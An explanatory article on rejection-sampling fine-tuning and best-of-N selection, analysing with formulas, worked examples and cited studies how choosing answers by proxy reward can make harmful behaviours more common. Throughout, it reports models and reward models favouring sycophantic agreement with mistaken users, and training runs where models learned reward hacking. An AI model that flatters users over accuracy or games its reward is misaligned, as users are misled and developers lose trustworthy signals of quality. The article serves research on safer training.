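# Training a language model on its highest-scoring answers without checking them for safety

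## How a model is trained on its own best-scoring answers

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is a way to improve a language model using its own answers. Developers draw several answers to each of many prompts, score them automatically, and train the model to imitate the top scorers. The method takes little extra work because nobody has to write the answers and developers already run the same training step for other purposes. Its weakness is that the score measures quality imperfectly. If harmful answers tend to score well, they make up a larger share of the training set than of the model's ordinary output, and the trained model may give them more often, even though nobody chose any answer for being harmful.

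A chatbot starts out as a network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. This network can continue text fluently but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good answers and adjust the network's parameters to make those answers more probable. Good answers are expensive to write. However, a language model normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has learned, so it can give different answers to the same prompt, some better than others. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses this variation by training the model on its own highest-scoring answers. The name comes from a statistical method that draws samples from a distribution that is easy to sample and discards those that fail a test, as Lambert explains in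 *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of an online textbook.

### Where the score comes from

Developers want answers that are correct, useful and honest, but no program can measure those qualities directly from a text. They instead use a proxy reward, which is a measurable substitute. For a mathematics problem, the proxy can be a program that compares the final number with the known solution. This comes close to measuring what developers want, though wrong reasoning can still produce a right number. No such program exists for advice or an essay, so developers rely on users' approval or on a reward model, a second model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer.

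To build a reward model, developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which one they choose. The usual assumption is that every answer *a* to a prompt *x* has an underlying quality *r(x, a)*, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the two qualities:

$$P(a^1 \text{ beats } a^2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a^1)}}{e^{r(x,a^1)} + e^{r(x,a^2)}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model until the formula makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score would not change the predictions. Pairwise comparisons alone therefore give the scale no point above which an answer is good enough, but researchers can add one. *Best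 of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) describes simulated training data in which a classifier rates each answer from −1 to 1, with zero as the boundary between unacceptable and acceptable answers.

The training uses people's choices to approximate what the developers want, and a reward model to approximate people's choices. The accuracy of the second approximation can be measured. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) trained a reward model on human comparisons that agreed with the human choice in 75.48% of validation pairs, compared with 68% for an existing public model and 50% for random guessing. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from inconsistency among the people themselves. The first approximation has no such figure, because nobody has the developers' real wishes in a form that a program could compare with people's choices.

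Training can also teach a model to exploit errors in the scoring, so that it gets a high score without doing what its developers intended. This is called reward hacking. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek gives it as one reason for not using learned reward models in reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. DeepSeek did use preference scores in a later stage, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because it had found that using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking.

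### One round, step by step

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, give a complete configuration. They applied the method to OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, using a public dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. One round went as follows:

1. Sample. The current model writes 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, which makes 65,536 answers.
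2. Score. A reward model gives every answer a number.
3. Select. For each prompt the highest-scoring answer stays and the other 31 go. That leaves 2,048 answers, about 3% of the total.
4. Imitate. The researchers fine-tune the model on those 2,048 prompts and answers, just as they would on answers written by people.

The updated model then writes the answers for the next round, and Lin and colleagues ran ten rounds. Over that many rounds, the model writes about 655,000 answers and trains on about 20,000 of them, and the procedure doesn't require a person to read any of the answers.

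### Which answers stay, and how many rounds

Training examples can be selected by taking the best answer to each prompt, or by pooling all the answers and taking the highest scorers overall. Lambert compares the two rules on a small example with five prompts and four answers each. The best answers to the five prompts score 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The five highest scores overall are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, so the third prompt contributes two answers and the fifth contributes none. Selecting per prompt always produces a training example for each prompt, even when all its answers are bad. Pooling can skip such a prompt, but it relies on scores being comparable between prompts, and there is little assurance of that if the reward model was trained only on pairs of answers to the same prompt.

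Some developers keep more than one answer per prompt. *From Clicks to Preference* (2025) describes a system that suggests queries to chatbot users. The model generates 50 candidates, a reward model ranks them, and the top three distinct ones become training examples.

A threshold rule keeps every answer that scores high enough. With a program that marks answers right or wrong, this means keeping every correct one. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, did this with a counting task, drawing 192 answers to each of 100 prompts of mixed difficulty. Of the 19,200 answers 7,961 went into training, and only 595 of those came from the hard prompts, which made up a third of the set. A threshold therefore tilts the training data towards whatever the model already does well. One can limit this by capping the number per prompt, as in *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation*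 (2026), where the model writes eight answers and only the first to pass the test stays. (In that case the smaller of two models gained nothing: no checkpoint beat the starting point on the development set.)

Several judges, human or artificial, can also compare the answers to a prompt, and the answer that most of them prefer goes into the training set. *GLM-4.5* (2025), the technical report of an open-weight model, describes a pass-or-fail version in which multiple judge models assess whether an attempt at a tool-using task succeeded, and only successful attempts remain.

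Training can run for a single round, with all the answers sampled from the starting model, or for several, with each round sampling from the latest model. With several rounds, anything the first round made more common turns up more often among the candidates for the second. Lin and colleagues chose iteration because they found it far more sample-efficient. Chaudhry's results also improved with iteration, from 66.9% of test problems solved after one round to 70.1% after three.

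### Choosing at answering time

A developer can also sample, score and select answers without training the model. In best-of-N sampling, the system generates N answers to a user's prompt, returns the one with the highest proxy reward and discards the rest. Lambert stresses that this leaves the underlying model unchanged. It also takes N answers' worth of computing for every prompt. Dong and colleagues present their training loop as a way to get the benefit without that repeated computation, because the model learns to produce in one attempt roughly what best-of-N would have selected.

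The difference between best-of-N sampling and fine-tuning on its outputs matters for safety. If best-of-N sampling favours a bad habit, a developer can turn off the selection and the habit returns to its old rate. After fine-tuning, the habit is in the model's parameters, so it appears even in a single draw with no reward model running, and possibly on prompts unlike those in the training set.

### What the discarded answers teach

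The final step uses the same objective as any supervised fine-tuning. Lambert describes it as the loss function of instruction tuning, and *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* calls it "ordinary offline likelihood training". In *WHALE* (2026), which applies the method to tool-using agents, the quantity to maximise is, apart from an averaging factor and in slightly simpler notation,

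$$\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,S}\ \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *S* is the set of accepted answers, *y_t* is the token at position *t* of an answer, and *p_θ* is the probability that the model gives that token after the prompt and all the earlier tokens. Training raises these probabilities, token by token.

The formula leaves out the scores and every answer outside *S*. An answer that won its group with 0.9 counts the same as one that won with 0.6. The training step would be identical if the 31 rejected answers had never existed, as long as the same winner went into the set. Probabilities must sum to one, so raising some lowers others, but nothing in the formula specifically targets the faults that caused the rejections. A rejected answer that closely resembles an accepted one may even become more probable.

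The usual forms of reinforcement learning also learn from low-scoring answers. GRPO, a common algorithm, takes each answer's score, subtracts the average of its group and divides by the group's spread. Answers below the average get a negative weight, and training makes them less probable. Chaudhry ran GRPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the same 73 prompts with the same marking program. GRPO reached 77.8% on the test problems, while one round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning reached 66.9%, no better than the untrained model's 67.3%. Fresher samples explain part of the gap. GRPO samples from a newly updated model at each of its 300 steps, and the three-round version of rejection-sampling fine-tuning closed about 30% of the gap by refreshing its samples. The experiment does not isolate the cause of the rest, so it can't all be credited to learning from low-scoring answers. It also covers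 only one synthetic task and one small model.

A model trained to imitate accepted answers also copies features that played no part in their acceptance. In *CacheRL* (2026), researchers had GPT-5 grade 1,527 examples of a model using software tools and kept the 673 that scored at least three out of five. The kept examples averaged 1.5 tool calls, against 8.1 in the original training data, because their source was already limited to five calls or fewer, not because of the grading. The model learned this brevity along with the quality. Training on these examples alone cut its rate of tool use from 83% to 52%, and the researchers had to mix the old data back in to undo the effect.

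Some developers now exclude the faulty parts of an answer from what the model learns to imitate. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) used a critic model to judge each step of failed programming attempts. They kept the wrong steps as context but masked them, which means leaving them out of the training loss. On a benchmark of real software bugs, discarding failed attempts entirely raised the share of bugs fixed by 2.4%, while masking only the wrong steps raised it by 3.7%. *GLM-5* (2026) describes the same masking. Masking stops the model from learning to imitate the wrong steps, but it doesn't train the model to avoid them.

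### Use in published training pipelines

Lambert calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods in its area. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, list the Llama models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 among those trained with it or with best-of-N selection. DeepSeek had already used rejection sampling in late 2024 to select fine-tuning data for DeepSeek-V3 from candidates generated by specialist models, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). For DeepSeek-R1, the company sampled several answers to each reasoning prompt and kept only the correct ones. This produced about 600,000 training examples, to which it added some 200,000 on other subjects. The larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B used much the same method, according to Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

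The method remained in use in 2026. GLM-5's developers used it for logic, coding and agent data. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for robots and other physical agents, reports drawing four answers per query and keeping about a million examples after filtering. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) instead describes merging specialist models by having the final model generate text and learn to match its teachers' probabilities.

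The phrase "its own answers" applies only loosely to several of these pipelines. A specialist model or a later checkpoint often writes the candidates, and training on the selected answers then starts from an earlier checkpoint. The trained model therefore picks up traits from answers it did not write.

The kind of score matters more for safety. Much of the published work applies the method to mathematics and code, where answers can be scored with a program or a reference solution. Where neither is available, the score comes from a model of learned preferences. GLM-4.5's developers used reward models to filter responses to subjective questions. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025), on a model that handles images and video, describes using a reward model to choose the best samples for further fine-tuning, and credits this and related steps with raising an average benchmark score from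 75.32 to 76.33. *Helios* (2025), on a model for the energy industry, uses the standard form of both the pairwise reward model and the selection of top-scoring answers.

### Harmful behaviour and safety checks

A harmful behaviour is something a model does in its answers that harms users or others, such as flattering people who are mistaken or writing code that cheats its tests. To count how often it happens, researchers need a yes-or-no verdict on each answer, which Africa and Mani write as an indicator that equals 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. In one of their test cases, a user suggests that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8. The correct answer is 6, so a model that confirms the user's figure is showing sycophancy, which means putting agreement with the user ahead of accuracy.

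A safety check is a test of whether a sampled answer is harmful, made separately from the proxy reward. DeepSeek's two reward models show how much the two measurements can differ. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers to score only the final summary that the user reads. It trained its safety model on answers to 106,000 prompts, individually labelled safe or unsafe, to score the reasoning as well. DeepSeek used both models in a later stage of reinforcement learning. The filters it lists for its 600,000 selected reasoning examples concern correctness and readability.

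Some developers instead combine safety with other criteria in a single score. For one of GLM-4.5's reward models, annotators considered instruction following, safety and factual correctness together and gave one overall preference. Safety then affects the score, but an answer can make up for a safety lapse by doing well on the other criteria, and the final score does not show whether this has happened.

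A high score therefore does not mean that an answer is safe. The winner is the highest-scoring of 32 answers to the same prompt, so if all 32 flatter the user, the winner does too. If only some do, the effect of selection depends on whether the flattering answers mostly rank near the top or the bottom.

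## When choosing by score makes a behaviour more common

The argument that selecting answers by score makes a harmful behaviour more common has four premises:

1. The model shows the behaviour in some of its answers, but not in all of them.
2. Answers that show it score higher than other answers to the same prompt, either on average or in the top range of scores.
3. Developers keep the highest scorers and discard the rest.
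4. The model learns to imitate the answers they keep.

If all four conditions hold, the trained model shows the behaviour more often than before. This can happen even if the reward model doesn't score answers higher for being harmful. For example, people may prefer warm answers, and if flattering answers tend to be warm, selecting for warmth will also select more flattering answers.

### What follows if a premise is false

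Selection only changes the mix of answers that the model already gives. If the model never shows a behaviour, there is no such answer to choose, and if it always does, there is no alternative. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a formula for the shift that contains the factor *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the behaviour's starting rate on a prompt, so the shift vanishes at both extremes. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

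This condition applies to each prompt separately. A model that flatters in every answer to half of its prompts, and in none to the other half, flatters 50% of the time overall. Choosing the best answer to each prompt leaves that rate unchanged, but pooling answers across prompts could change it by taking more from some prompts than from others. The number of samples also matters. In Lin and colleagues' configuration, with 65,536 answers per round, a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per answer has only about a 6% chance of appearing in a given round.

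If harmful answers score the same as the rest, selection does not change their rate. If they score lower, selection makes them rarer, so the same procedure can amplify one behaviour and suppress another. For instance, a reward model that reliably penalised wrong arithmetic would keep most answers that sycophantically confirm a wrong sum out of the training set.

The effect also depends on how answers are selected. Choosing at random would not change how common the behaviour is, and discarding only the worst few answers usually has a weaker effect than keeping only the best of 32. If the developer also removes harmful answers with a separate safety check that works, the argument that selection makes harmful behaviour more common no longer holds.

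The premise that the model imitates its training set can fail in two ways. After light training, the model may pick up only part of the change in the training set. Training can also change the rate of the behaviour for reasons unrelated to selection. When Africa and Mani fine-tuned models on a single answer per prompt, without scoring, the average rate of reward hacking fell by 7.1 percentage points. A change after rejection-sampling fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence about the effect of selection unless researchers compare the model with one trained on unselected answers.

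### One round in numbers

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 5% of the time, and each answer scores either high or low. High scores go to 60% of the harmful answers and 20% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 30 of the 50 harmful ones and 190 of the 950 harmless ones score high. Most of these 220 high scorers are harmless, but 13.6% are harmful, well above the original 5%. Only 20 of the 780 low scorers, or 2.6%, are harmful.

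Suppose also that best-of-N sampling chooses at random between ties. The winner scores low only if all N answers do, which has probability 0.78^N. The chance that the winner is harmful is therefore

$$0.136 \times (1 - 0.78^N) + 0.026 \times 0.78^N$$

This comes to 9.5% with four samples and 13.4% with sixteen. It cannot exceed 13.6%, because the score does not distinguish one high-scoring answer from another. More samples change almost nothing once the candidates are almost certain to include a high-scoring answer.

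*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar levelling-off. In its example, a model gives one of two outputs with equal probability, and the reward is 1 for one and 0 for the other. Best-of-n returns the better output with probability 1 − 1/2^n, so the distribution of selected outputs soon stops moving further from the original model's as n grows. A commonly used formula had implied that the difference would grow without limit. A score with many levels may not level off so early, and the effect of a large n then depends on which answers score highest.

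### How harm varies with the score

With more than two score levels, the figures of 2.6% and 13.6% become points on a curve. Africa and Mani define η(s), using the Greek letter eta, as the probability that an answer is harmful, given that its proxy reward is *s*:

$$\eta(s) = P(M = 1 \mid S = s)$$

Here *M* equals 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, *S* is the proxy reward, and the prompt is fixed. The paper's Proposition 3.2 covers selecting the highest-scoring of N independent answers, with ties broken at random. If η never falls as the score rises, the selected answer is at least as likely to be harmful as a single random answer, and its chance of being harmful never falls as N grows. If η never rises with the score, the selected answer is at most as likely to be harmful as a random one, and its chance of being harmful never rises as N grows.

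The proof has three steps:

1. The best of N scores tends to be higher than a single score. It is at most *t* only if all N scores are, which has probability P(S ≤ t)^N, and this is never larger than P(S ≤ t). The same comparison shows that the best of sixteen scores tends to be higher than the best of four.
2. The selection rule uses nothing but the scores. Once the winner's score is known, the winner's chance of being harmful is therefore the value of η at that score. The rate of harm is the average of η over single scores before selection, and the average of η over winning scores afterwards.
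3. If η never falls as the score rises, a shift towards higher scores cannot lower its average. If η never rises, such a shift cannot raise its average.

In the two-level example, η rises from 2.6% to 13.6%, so the proposition predicts amplification that grows with N, as the calculation found. The paper's main text states a strict inequality, but the proof supports slightly less, because a flat η curve satisfies the condition and produces no change. A corollary in the appendix gives a strict increase when η rises over part of the range of scores the model produces.

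Based on the proposition, developers could run a test before any training. They would sample answers, score them, label them as harmful or harmless, and plot the rate of harm against the score. If the curve is flat, selection should have little effect, and most of the curves that Africa and Mani measured were close to flat. The test has to compare answers to the same prompt. For example, users who share good news may always get flattering, high-scoring answers. Mixing these with answers to other prompts would make the curve slope upwards, even though choosing the best answer to each prompt would not change the rate of flattery.

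### The covariance identity

A second formula works for any selection rule and any shape of η. Give each answer a weight *w* proportional to its chance of entering the training set. Write E for an average over the model's answers. The rate of harm is E[M] before selection and E[Mw]/E[w] afterwards, so the change is

$$\frac{E[Mw]}{E[w]} - E[M] = \frac{E[Mw] - E[M]\,E[w]}{E[w]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(M, w)}{E[w]}$$

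The covariance, Cov(M, w), is positive when harmful answers have a higher average weight than harmless ones, and negative when they have a lower one. In the example, a rule that keeps every high-scoring answer gives those answers weight 1 and low-scoring answers weight 0. The covariance is 0.03 − 0.05 × 0.22 = 0.019. Dividing by the average weight of 0.22 gives 0.086, which is the rise in the share of harmful answers from 5% to 13.6%.

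Evolutionary biologists call this the selection term of the Price equation. *Natural selection. VI. Partitioning the information in fitness and characters* (2013) derives it the same way, with fitness in place of the weight and any measurable trait in place of harm. *The Price equation program* (2018) covers the closest case, in which every individual is type 0 or type 1 and the covariance gives the change in the frequency of type 1. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) applies the equation to AI systems and interprets the term to mean that selection raises the average of any quantity that correlates positively with fitness in the current population.

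The full Price equation has a second term, for changes in a trait as it passes from parent to offspring. *The Price equation program* sets this term to zero by assuming that individuals keep their type. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the training step takes the place of inheritance. The covariance identity describes the training set exactly, but the trained model only if it copies the training set's rate of harm. Africa and Mani saw reward hacking fall without any selection, and that change would belong to the second term.

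Shapira and colleagues derive the weight for best-of-N sampling. Let *U* be the share of the model's answers to the prompt that score no higher than a given answer. Its weight is then

$$w = N\,U^{N-1}$$

The average weight is 1, so the change in the rate is N times the covariance between *M* and *U*^(N−1). With N = 4, an answer in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.5, one at the 90th percentile has 2.9, and one at the very top has 4. The paper also applies the identity beyond rejection sampling, to an idealised form of reinforcement learning that maximises reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In that case, the weight grows exponentially with the reward.

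### A limit on the effect of one round

Since *U* cannot exceed 1, no answer has a weight above N, and best-of-N sampling can raise the rate of a behaviour at most N-fold. Shapira and colleagues' proof of the weight formula assumes that no two answers tie for first place, but the limit holds without that assumption. The winner can be harmful only if at least one of the N answers is harmful. If each has probability *p* of being harmful, that happens with probability

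$$1 - (1-p)^N \le Np$$

Beirami and colleagues derive the exact probability that best-of-n returns a given answer. It is F^n − G^n, where *F* is the share of the model's answers that score no higher and *G* is the share that score strictly lower. This is never more than n times the answer's original probability, F − G, so the same limit applies to individual answers.

A behaviour comes close to the N-fold limit only if it is rare and nearly always gets the top score. If harmful answers made up 0.1% of the output and always outranked harmless ones, best-of-32 would return one about 3.2% of the time. If they made up 5%, best-of-four would return one at most 18.5% of the time. The worked example reaches about half that rate because 40% of its harmful answers score low. The limit applies to a single round, so two rounds of choosing the best of 32 and imitating it perfectly could make a very rare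 behaviour about a thousand times more common.

### Higher on average or higher at the top

The premise about scores allows harmful answers to have a higher average score without reaching the top, or to reach the top despite a lower average. Which case matters depends on the number of samples, N. With two samples and no ties, the covariance is positive exactly when a random harmful answer outscores a random harmless one more than half the time. As N grows, almost all the weight moves to the highest-ranked answers.

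Shapira and colleagues use a simple case to show that the direction of the effect can reverse in reinforcement learning, and the same pattern of scores reverses it in best-of-N sampling. Suppose that every harmful answer scores 1, while 90% of the harmless answers score 0 and 10% score 2. Harmful answers have a much higher average score, 1 against 0.2, but the highest-scoring answers are all harmless. If 5% of answers are harmful initially, best-of-8 raises the rate to 16.4% and best-of-32 lowers it to 3.4%. As the score increases, η rises from 0 to 100% and then falls back to 0, so Proposition 3.2 does not cover this case, yet amplification still occurs at N = 8. The proposition's condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary, although its heading in the paper uses "iff".

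The opposite pattern is a bigger problem for anyone testing a system. Suppose every harmless answer scores 1, while 90% of the harmful answers score 0 and 10% score 2. Choosing the best of 4 samples cuts the rate of harmful answers from 5% to 2.0%, but choosing the best of 32 raises it to 14.8%. A developer who tested with 4 samples and then trained on the best of 32 would see the rate fall in the test but train on data in which it had risen.

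In practice, average scores can still help predict which behaviour selection will favour. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, scored them with public reward models, and sorted the prompts by which group had the higher average. They then had a different model answer the prompts without instructions to agree or correct, and applied best-of-N sampling. As N increased, the share of selected answers that were sycophantic rose on prompts where agreement had the higher average and fell on those where correction did. This supports the step from scores to selected answers, including the prediction that selection can make a behaviour either more or less common. The researchers did not train a model on the selected answers, so the experiment does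 not test whether a model would learn to imitate them.

### Several rounds

If the developer keeps every high-scoring answer and the model imitates them, the increase in harmful answers from the worked example can repeat. The model starts with odds of 1 harmful answer to 19 harmless ones. A harmful answer is three times as likely to score high as a harmless one (60% against 20%), so selection triples the odds to 3 to 19. If nothing else changes, each further round triples them again.

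| Rounds completed | Odds of harm | Share of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 19 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 3 : 19 | 13.6% |
| 2 | 9 : 19 | 32.1% |
| 3 | 27 : 19 | 58.7% |
| 4 | 81 : 19 | 81.0% |

The odds grow by the same factor each round, but the share rises fastest in the middle of the table and more slowly as it approaches 100%. If the two percentages were swapped, the odds would shrink to a third each round, and the share would fall from 5% to 1.7% after the first round.

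The calculation assumes that the model exactly reproduces the proportion of harmful answers in its training set, that there are enough samples for chance to average out, and that the developer adds no other data and runs no safety check. It also assumes that 60% of harmful answers and 20% of harmless ones score high in every round, which is harder to justify. A fixed reward model always gives the same answer the same score, so if a model imitated the high scorers perfectly, all its answers in the next round would score high. Selection would then discard nothing, and the proportion of harmful answers would stay at 13.6%.

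The tripling continues only if a high score depends partly on luck. Suppose the score is a user's approval, and any flattering answer pleases 60% of users while any honest one pleases 20%. The flattering answers that win approval are then no different from those that don't, so when a model imitates them, its flattering answers still please 60% of users in the next round. The example fits noisy user feedback better than a fixed reward model. With a real reward model, the result probably lies between the two cases, because imitation is imperfect and new prompts bring new variation in scores.

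The selection rule also affects how quickly the behaviour becomes more common. If the developer used best-of-4 instead of keeping all the high scorers, and the other assumptions held, the behaviour's rate would be 9.5%, 17.6%, 30.8% and 48.9% after rounds one to four.

### How amplification differs from overoptimisation

Researchers call a related problem overoptimisation, in which stronger selection for a proxy eventually lowers the true quality of the answers. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains overoptimisation as a gap between the proxy and the true reward, which nobody observes. At first, a high proxy reward goes with real quality. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards kinds of answer that were scarce in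 the evaluator's training data, and for those answers a high proxy reward no longer reflects quality.

Best-of-N sampling can make a behaviour more common without any training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 statistical review, points out that a larger N may make it easier to find answers that exploit the reward model's errors. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* reports a small experiment in which best-of-N became less reliable on hard prompts as N grew. The experiment used film reviews, a 270-million-parameter model and a sentiment classifier in place of human judgement, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't show how large it would be in a modern chatbot.

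Amplification is a change in the rate of one behaviour, whereas overoptimisation is a fall in average quality. Amplification can happen even if the proxy does not break down at high scores. In the worked example, the relationship between harm and score is the same throughout, yet the rate rises from 5% to 6.9% with two samples. Choosing a smaller N, which limits overoptimisation, would reduce this amplification but not prevent it.

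Average quality can improve even as harm becomes more common. Suppose the score also reflects usefulness, so that a harmless answer is worth 10 points if it scores high and 5 if it scores low, while a harmful answer is worth 0. The other figures come from the worked example.

| Answers sampled | Harmful winners | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.70 |
| 2 | 6.9% | 6.35 |
| 4 | 9.5% | 7.24 |
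| 16 | 13.4% | 8.57 |
| No limit | 13.6% | 8.64 |

Both columns rise all the way down, so there is no overoptimisation at any N. Most of the winners are harmless answers that have become more useful, and this gain outweighs the loss from the additional harmful ones. The covariance identity holds for any property of an answer, so with true quality *Q* in place of *M*, the change in average quality is Cov(Q, w)/E[w]. A weight can have a positive covariance with both quality and harm, in which case both increase.

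Whether quality has improved depends on how bad a harmful answer is. If each one counts as −34 points instead of 0, the gain from keeping only high scorers disappears, and if it counts as anything worse, average quality falls. The benefit may well outweigh the harm when the harmful answers are mild flattery, but few people would accept an increase from 5% to 13.6% in advice that gets someone injured in exchange for better answers elsewhere. If the average gives such answers too little weight, it will still rise, so a developer who watches only average quality could miss the growth in harm.

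## Why harmful answers can earn high scores

Selecting answers by score makes a behaviour more common only if answers that show it tend to score higher than those that don't. This can happen directly, when the score rewards the behaviour itself. For example, people like flattery, so a reward model trained on their choices may give flattering answers higher scores. It can also happen indirectly, when the behaviour earns no credit but the answers that contain it happen to be better in other ways. Either way, η(s), the probability of harm at a given score, can rise with the score.

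Researchers can use matched pairs to test whether a score favours a harmful behaviour directly or indirectly. They take an answer, rewrite it to show the behaviour without changing anything else, and score both versions. If the rewritten version scores higher, the score favours the behaviour directly. If it doesn't, but answers with the behaviour still outscore the model's other answers to the same prompt, the advantage is indirect and comes from other features of those answers. A better reward model can remove the direct advantage, but the indirect one can remain even when the behaviour itself lowers the score.

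### How raters' preferences enter the score

Shapira and colleagues worked out which comparisons can teach a reward model to favour agreement. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, so that some answers agree with the user and others correct the mistake. A comparison between two agreeing answers, or between two corrections, gives no information about which group should score higher. Only mixed pairs do. For those pairs the paper defines a bias statistic, the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer:

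$$B = \text{average of } \ln \frac{P(\text{raters choose the agreeing answer})}{P(\text{raters choose the correction})}$$

Suppose the usual pairwise formula describes the raters exactly and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity. Then agreeing answers score higher on average when *B* is positive and lower when it is negative.

The statistic averages log-odds, not votes, so a few lopsided comparisons can outweigh many mild ones. Suppose a model has one way to correct the user and ten equally likely ways to agree. Raters choose each of nine agreeing answers over the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is dangerous, and they choose it only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of the votes, but *B* is about −0.1, so the correction scores higher than the average agreeing answer.

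The same example shows how selecting the highest-scoring answer can turn a mild preference into a certainty. A 60% preference puts each of the nine milder answers about 0.4 points above the correction. People's votes vary, but a reward model gives an answer the same score every time, so best-of-N sampling will never return the correction if one of those nine is among the candidates. Real answers also differ in other aspects of quality, so a 0.4-point lead decides the outcome only when the answers are otherwise close.

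Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour answers that agree with the user. Such an answer may feel more supportive, even to a rater who doesn't share the user's belief. Or the rater may hold the same misconception and mistake the wrong answer for the right one. They conjecture that the second reason would make the bias stronger when users rate the answers to their own prompts, as with a chatbot's thumbs-up button, but they do not test this.

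### How much people prefer agreement

People's recorded choices show a fairly weak preference for answers that agree with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examined three public datasets in which people chose between answers. It used a language model to grade each answer's agreement with the user on a seven-level scale, and compared the chosen answers with the alternatives.

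| Dataset | Chosen answer agreed more | Equally | Less | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Leaving out the ties, people chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third.

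Some of this preference is appropriate, because a user who is right deserves agreement. When users made correct factual claims, the difference was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. Cases where the user is wrong are more revealing, and the results there vary by dataset. On mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The high figure for Chatbot Arena fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, since its users vote on answers to their own prompts. But the datasets also differ in their users, subjects and instructions, so the comparison can't show whether the conjecture is right.

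These results are evidence against the simple explanation that human feedback teaches flattery because people generally want it, but a narrower explanation is still possible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset in which many users are correct may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement itself earns reward. They analysed the choices without training a model on them, so they did not test whether this happens.

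### What reward models and AI judges favour

Reward models often score a mistaken user's answer above the correct one. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models, including the one at the top of a leading benchmark. For each model, the researchers kept only the questions on which it gave the correct answer its highest score. They then added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt and scored the answers again. The best of the five models scored the user's wrong answer above the correct one in 24% of cases, and the worst did so in 63%. Gaps in subject knowledge can't explain the change, because each model had scored the same questions correctly without the suggestion.

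Shapira and colleagues found a similar share when they scored answers to prompts containing a false belief. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the belief had a higher average score than answers that corrected it. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged a previous answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?") than when the user tentatively suggested a wrong one. On this evidence, selecting the highest-scoring answers would make sycophancy more common on a large minority of such prompts and rarer on the rest.

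Neither result shows how much of the tendency comes from the human raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared human raters with models on 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. A language model rewrote an answer to each question to make it more sycophantic, then rewrote that version to remove the sycophancy, so that any other effects of rewriting would appear in both. Human raters preferred the sycophantic version about half the time, so they had no preference on average, and four reward models preferred it at close to the same rate. Three general-purpose language models used as judges preferred it about 75–85% of the time. A developer who replaces human raters with an AI judge may therefore strengthen the direct route.

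Written principles don't necessarily prevent this. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that adds up weighted grades on a list of qualities. Its developers fitted the weights to the preferences of Gemma, a Google model, which judged answers under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, yet the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. This kind of reward model at least makes the problem visible, and a developer can force the weight to be zero or negative.

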